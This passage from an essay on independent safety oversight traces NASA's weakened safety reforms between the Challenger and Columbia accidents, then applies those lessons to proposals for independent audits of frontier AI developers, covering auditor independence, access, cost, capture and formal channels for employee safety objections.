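Feynman did not say who paid the group or whether it could stop a flight, so its success is better evidence for adversarial testing than for full independence. The group's influence also did not extend beyond the software. Some temperature sensors that fed the same computers had a known fault, and NASA was still using them 18 months later, when two failed at once and forced it to call off a launch. If NASA's general culture had produced the good software, the sensors would probably have received the same care.

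Managers had suggested cutting the tests, which they considered unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history. Feynman objected that even a small change to one part of a program could cause errors in another, and that users kept asking for changes. He thought NASA should save money by making fewer changes. Developers who expect a hostile test probably make fewer mistakes, but nobody can count the mistakes they avoided, so a check that finds six errors can look like a waste of money.

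### What NASA changed after Challenger

Before 1986, most of NASA's safety staff reported to the managers whose work they were supposed to check. The Commission recommended a new headquarters safety office, led by an official who reported to the head of NASA. The office would have enough staff, direct authority over safety work throughout the agency, and no responsibility for running programs. The Commission also recommended that NASA set a flight rate that matched its resources.

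NASA spent 32 months redesigning the booster joint and returning the shuttle to flight. It moved management of the program from Johnson to headquarters, and it created the safety office in July 1986. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the official in charge never received direct authority, and safety staff at the centers still depended on the programs for money. Several reviewers warned NASA about the arrangement:

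| Year | Reviewer | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress | The centers' safety offices got most of their money from activities they oversaw |
| 1999 | A team that NASA appointed after several close calls | NASA used past success to justify more risk, and its safety organization was not independent enough |
| 2001 | NASA's inspector general | Two safety jobs at Johnson overlapped, contrary to the program's own rules |
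| 2002 | A task force supported by the RAND Corporation | No truly independent safety body could halt a critical part of a mission |

NASA never centralized the funding. By 2003, one division chief at Johnson represented the center, the shuttle program and headquarters on safety. Before each launch, he also organized a safety review in which he had to assess his own activities.

The headquarters office signed the certificate that cleared each shuttle to fly, so it had a formal way to object. But the safety organization had no independent means of making detailed analyses. The Board wrote that in meetings, safety staff had to either approve the program's work or argue against people who almost always had more information.

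Outside pressure also weakened the reforms. The shuttle's budget lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in the decade before 2003. Under a 1996 contract, NASA transferred much of the safety work to a private company and dropped tens of thousands of required government inspections.

### Foam strikes and the loss of Columbia

The shuttle's designers had not expected foam from the external tank to hit the orbiter, just as they had not expected hot gas to reach the O-rings. Foam came off on many flights, and possibly on all of them. On about 10 percent of the flights with usable pictures, the tank lost foam from the left bipod ramp, a wedge near one of the struts that held the orbiter. Technicians replaced damaged heat-shield tiles after each flight, and NASA came to see the strikes as a maintenance issue.

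In October 2002, a large piece of foam from the ramp hit one of the boosters. Managers had classed earlier losses of ramp foam as in-flight anomalies, but they gave this one a lower status. They first set the deadline for corrective action after the next flight, then postponed it until after the following one, which was Columbia's last.

Foam struck Columbia 81.9 seconds after launch in January 2003. Engineers at four NASA centers began to study the strike without waiting for orders. The Debris Assessment Team asked for pictures of the orbiter in space, but program managers refused. The team then had to prove that the damage was dangerous without pictures that might have shown it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had inverted the burden of proof. The Rogers Commission had criticized NASA for the same thing in 1986, after the Challenger accident.

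The team had to rely on a computer model called Crater. The foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was meant for, and the engineers who ran it had only recently taken over the work. Nobody asked the more experienced group in California for help. The team cut its briefing to 40 minutes, and senior managers heard a three-minute version.

During Columbia's last flight, the head of the mission management team looked up NASA's reasons for flying again after the October foam strike and called them "lousy" in an email. A safety office with its own budget could have tested those reasons months earlier by firing foam at a wing panel, as the Board did after the crew had died.

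Sally Ride, who served on both investigations, said there were "echoes" of Challenger in Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board adopted the word and described both histories as the normalization of deviance. That description is weaker support for Vaughan's theory than it seems, because she was one of the experts the Board consulted. The Board also noted that engineers had written increasingly worried memos about Challenger's seals, but investigators found no similar memos about Columbia's foam.

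The Board overstated the likeness when it wrote that NASA had downgraded the booster joint from Criticality 1 to 1R before Challenger, as it later downgraded the foam problem. According to *The Silent Safety Program*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the joint had been in Criticality 1 since 1982, but much of the paperwork still carried the old 1R label. The label reflected a failure to update records, not a decision to downgrade the joint.

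### Reforms that lapsed and reforms NASA never made

Board member Steven Wallace said of NASA's problems, "It didn't get fixed last time", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster*. NASA had fixed some of them for a while, but the Board found that managers had undone many of the changes over time, especially those to communication and the oversight of contractors. The safety office never had the independence the Commission had asked for. Columbia is therefore good evidence that reforms can wear away, but it provides little evidence about how well an independent safety office would have worked.

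NASA had one outside adviser, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo fire of 1967. In 1985 the panel rightly told NASA to stop treating the shuttle as an operational vehicle, but NASA ignored it. In 1996 the panel reviewed the new contract and concluded that streamlining had not created unacceptable risks. That conclusion was probably too reassuring, since three years later another team found that cost-cutting was eroding NASA's ability to manage risk. Independence gave the panel's members less reason to mislead anyone, but it did not ensure that they knew enough to judge the risks or could make NASA act on their advice.

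NASA could not tell from safe flights whether its reforms were working. The shuttle flew 87 times without a loss between Challenger and Columbia, but there was a 42 percent chance of that happening even if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight. In September 2001, a NASA official nevertheless testified that the agency had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that no single office or person in the program's management was responsible for an integrated risk estimate, so it is hard to see who inside the program could have checked that claim.

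### A veto or control of the rules

The 2002 task force proposed that clearing a shuttle to fly should take "three keys", held by NASA, the contractor and an independent safety body, so that the safety body could stop any launch. The Board thought this imperfect and recommended a stronger arrangement, in which an independent technical authority would set the shuttle's technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly, and alone have the power to grant waivers. Headquarters would directly fund this authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

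A veto just before launch might not be enough, because so many waivers can accumulate by then. In 2003 NASA listed 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than 36 percent of those waivers, over 1,100, had not been reviewed in ten years. A safety officer with a veto over the launch would have faced all of these shortly before it, when stopping was most expensive. An authority over waivers would have considered each problem when it first arose. In 1983, for example, NASA would have needed its approval to fly with only one reliable seal in each booster joint.

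An authority with no stake in the schedule could be too cautious. People would blame it for an accident but rarely for a needless delay, so it might demand proof that nobody could give. NASA's response to the pessimistic Apollo forecasts shows that a program can react to excessive caution by abandoning the forecasting method altogether. Publishing the authority's reasons would help, because outsiders could then judge whether it had good cause to stop work.

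The Board found three working examples of such independence:

- Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, gives safety decisions to the people who own the technical requirements. Its director serves at least eight years.
- SUBSAFE, which the Navy started two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, lets managers change a requirement only with the agreement of the technical authority and of a separate body that verifies compliance.
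- The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research center funded by the government, reviews Air Force rockets from design to launch and states in a formal letter whether each one is ready.

The Navy had operated reactors for 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. By the same arithmetic as for the shuttle's clean record, the risk could still be as high as about 1 in 1,800 per reactor-year. The evidence for the Aerospace Corporation is less clear. The Board reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for launches with the corporation's reviews and 14.6 percent for commercial launches, but the two groups may have used different rockets, and the figures come from a briefing at one of the corporation's own forums. None of these examples shows how much independence contributed to the success, because all three organizations also had money, skilled staff and long experience.

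### Who would audit an AI developer

AI developers mostly define and run their own safety tests, just as Boeing employees did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. When developers give outside evaluators confidential information, they usually negotiate a separate contract each time and can influence what the evaluators examine, when they examine it and what they publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed replacing these arrangements with regular audits of whole companies, including their internal use of models, their security and how they make safety decisions.

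The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential material and rely less on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to audit at the third or fourth level.

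Much of the bias at NASA came from sincere people, so an AI audit could be useful even if it cannot yet catch a determined liar. But the auditor would have to see the results that the developer did not use, and a developer that believes its final estimate may not think to hand them over. Access to staff, test records and earlier drafts would make those results easier to find.

An audit's reliability depends as much on who chooses the auditor as on what the auditor sees. Suppose an honest auditor has a 20 percent chance of missing a serious flaw. If a company can hire up to four auditors and publish the first clean report, the chance that at least one will miss the flaw is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent. As with choosing the lowest of four honest estimates, this requires no dishonesty. Brundage and colleagues would limit this practice with standard terms of engagement, and would make auditors disclose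 financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Requiring companies to report every audit they start would also help.

They left partly open how auditors should be paid, and called for urgent work on making them less dependent on the companies they audit. Barkett and colleagues went further, proposing that evaluators get their funding from sources other than the developer, have access that doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation, and publish their own findings. Their model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes independently of airlines and regulators. The board is a good model for publishing findings, but it does most of its work after an accident.

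Developers could also let outside evaluators work inside the company for long periods, so that they can watch tests as they happen and notice when staff repeat one until it passes. The risk is that evaluators grow too close to the people they are checking. The Board had this worry about Kennedy Space Center, where NASA had put quality inspectors in the division that prepared shuttles for launch. A developer can also ask the evaluators to leave, unless a law or contract prevents it.

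Each arrangement corrects a different bias:

| Arrangement | What it could correct | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Audit that the developer commissions | Safety claims that nobody outside has verified | Choice of a lenient auditor or a narrow scope |
| Outside evaluators working in the company | Selective use of test results | Familiarity, and access that the company can end |
| Evaluators with separate funding and a legal right of access | Fear of losing a client | Gaps in expertise, and no power to stop a release |
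| Independent authority over releases or exceptions | Pressure on the final decision | The authority's own mistakes, and pressure from politicians |
| Protected right to object | Warnings that stop at a middle manager | A decision-maker who hears the warning and disagrees |

Brundage and colleagues recommended eight steps, none of which would let an auditor block a release. They relied mainly on customers, insurers and government buyers to demand good audits. This could work for failures that hurt customers, but less well for failures that hurt other people. A voluntary promise to accept audits is also weak, because a company can withdraw it when a bad result would be most expensive.

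### Expertise, secrecy, cost and capture

Barkett and colleagues pointed out that people learn how to evaluate frontier models largely by building them, so the expertise collects inside the companies. Outside auditors could fall further behind with each year of progress. They could partly address this by testing finished models as a customer would, as the shuttle's verification group did with its software. But testing a model from outside doesn't show whether its developer ignored an earlier warning, and judging that takes people who understand the work.

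Experts who can independently check an organization's risk estimates are expensive. The Aerospace Corporation employed about 2,200 technical staff and was the equivalent of a $500 million business. Rules meant to protect independence also reduce the number of available auditors, because the engineers who know most about a developer's models are often its recent employees. Brundage and colleagues suggested that several organizations could combine their specialists for one audit.

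Auditors also need access to confidential information they can't publish, such as details of a model's design or weaknesses in its safeguards. Under the proposal, a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises. Company boards and some regulators would see the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. This is reasonable, but it means the public has to trust the auditor's judgment about what to leave out.

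An audit can go out of date within days because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore wanted findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer held, and they wanted automatic monitoring between full reviews. Monitoring costs more than a single report, but an old certificate could do harm by reassuring people about a system that has changed.

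Auditors can come to share the industry's views, particularly if they hope for more work from it. The proposal would create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the body that oversees the accountants of US public companies. The industry could try to influence that body too. Several of the people who wrote the proposal work for organizations that already evaluate AI models or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Their experience makes the proposal more practical, but their employers could gain from a rule that required audits.

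### A right to an answer

People inside an organization often see a problem before any auditor does. Barkett and colleagues proposed that companies formally record safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them to someone outside the management chain under pressure to release. Under such a rule, the Thiokol engineers' objection would have reached Arnold Aldrich or Moore before Challenger's launch. The House committee found no evidence that this would have changed the decision, but someone would have had to answer the engineers' fear of blow-by in writing. In his signed recommendation, Kilminster relied on the margin against erosion and on the secondary ring, and said only that the temperature data were inconclusive about blow-by.

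A reporting channel does not ensure that employees report their concerns. In 2003 NASA had an anonymous safety reporting system and told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation. But during Columbia's flight, engineers at two centers discussed the foam strike by email and did not send their concerns to the mission management team. Others worked after hours to simulate landings with a blown tire, which the Board took as a sign that they were reluctant to raise the matter officially.

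Naval Reactors puts more of the burden on managers, expecting them to examine a decision critically themselves if nobody offers a minority opinion. If Thiokol and Marshall had followed that practice, they would have treated the silence after Stanley Reinartz asked for objections as a reason to keep asking questions.

Legal protection for whistleblowers would make speaking up less risky and could bring out warnings that managers had blocked. It would not give employees evidence they lack or oblige anyone to act on their warnings. Anonymity also offers little protection on a small team, where a manager may know that only three people have seen a particular test result.
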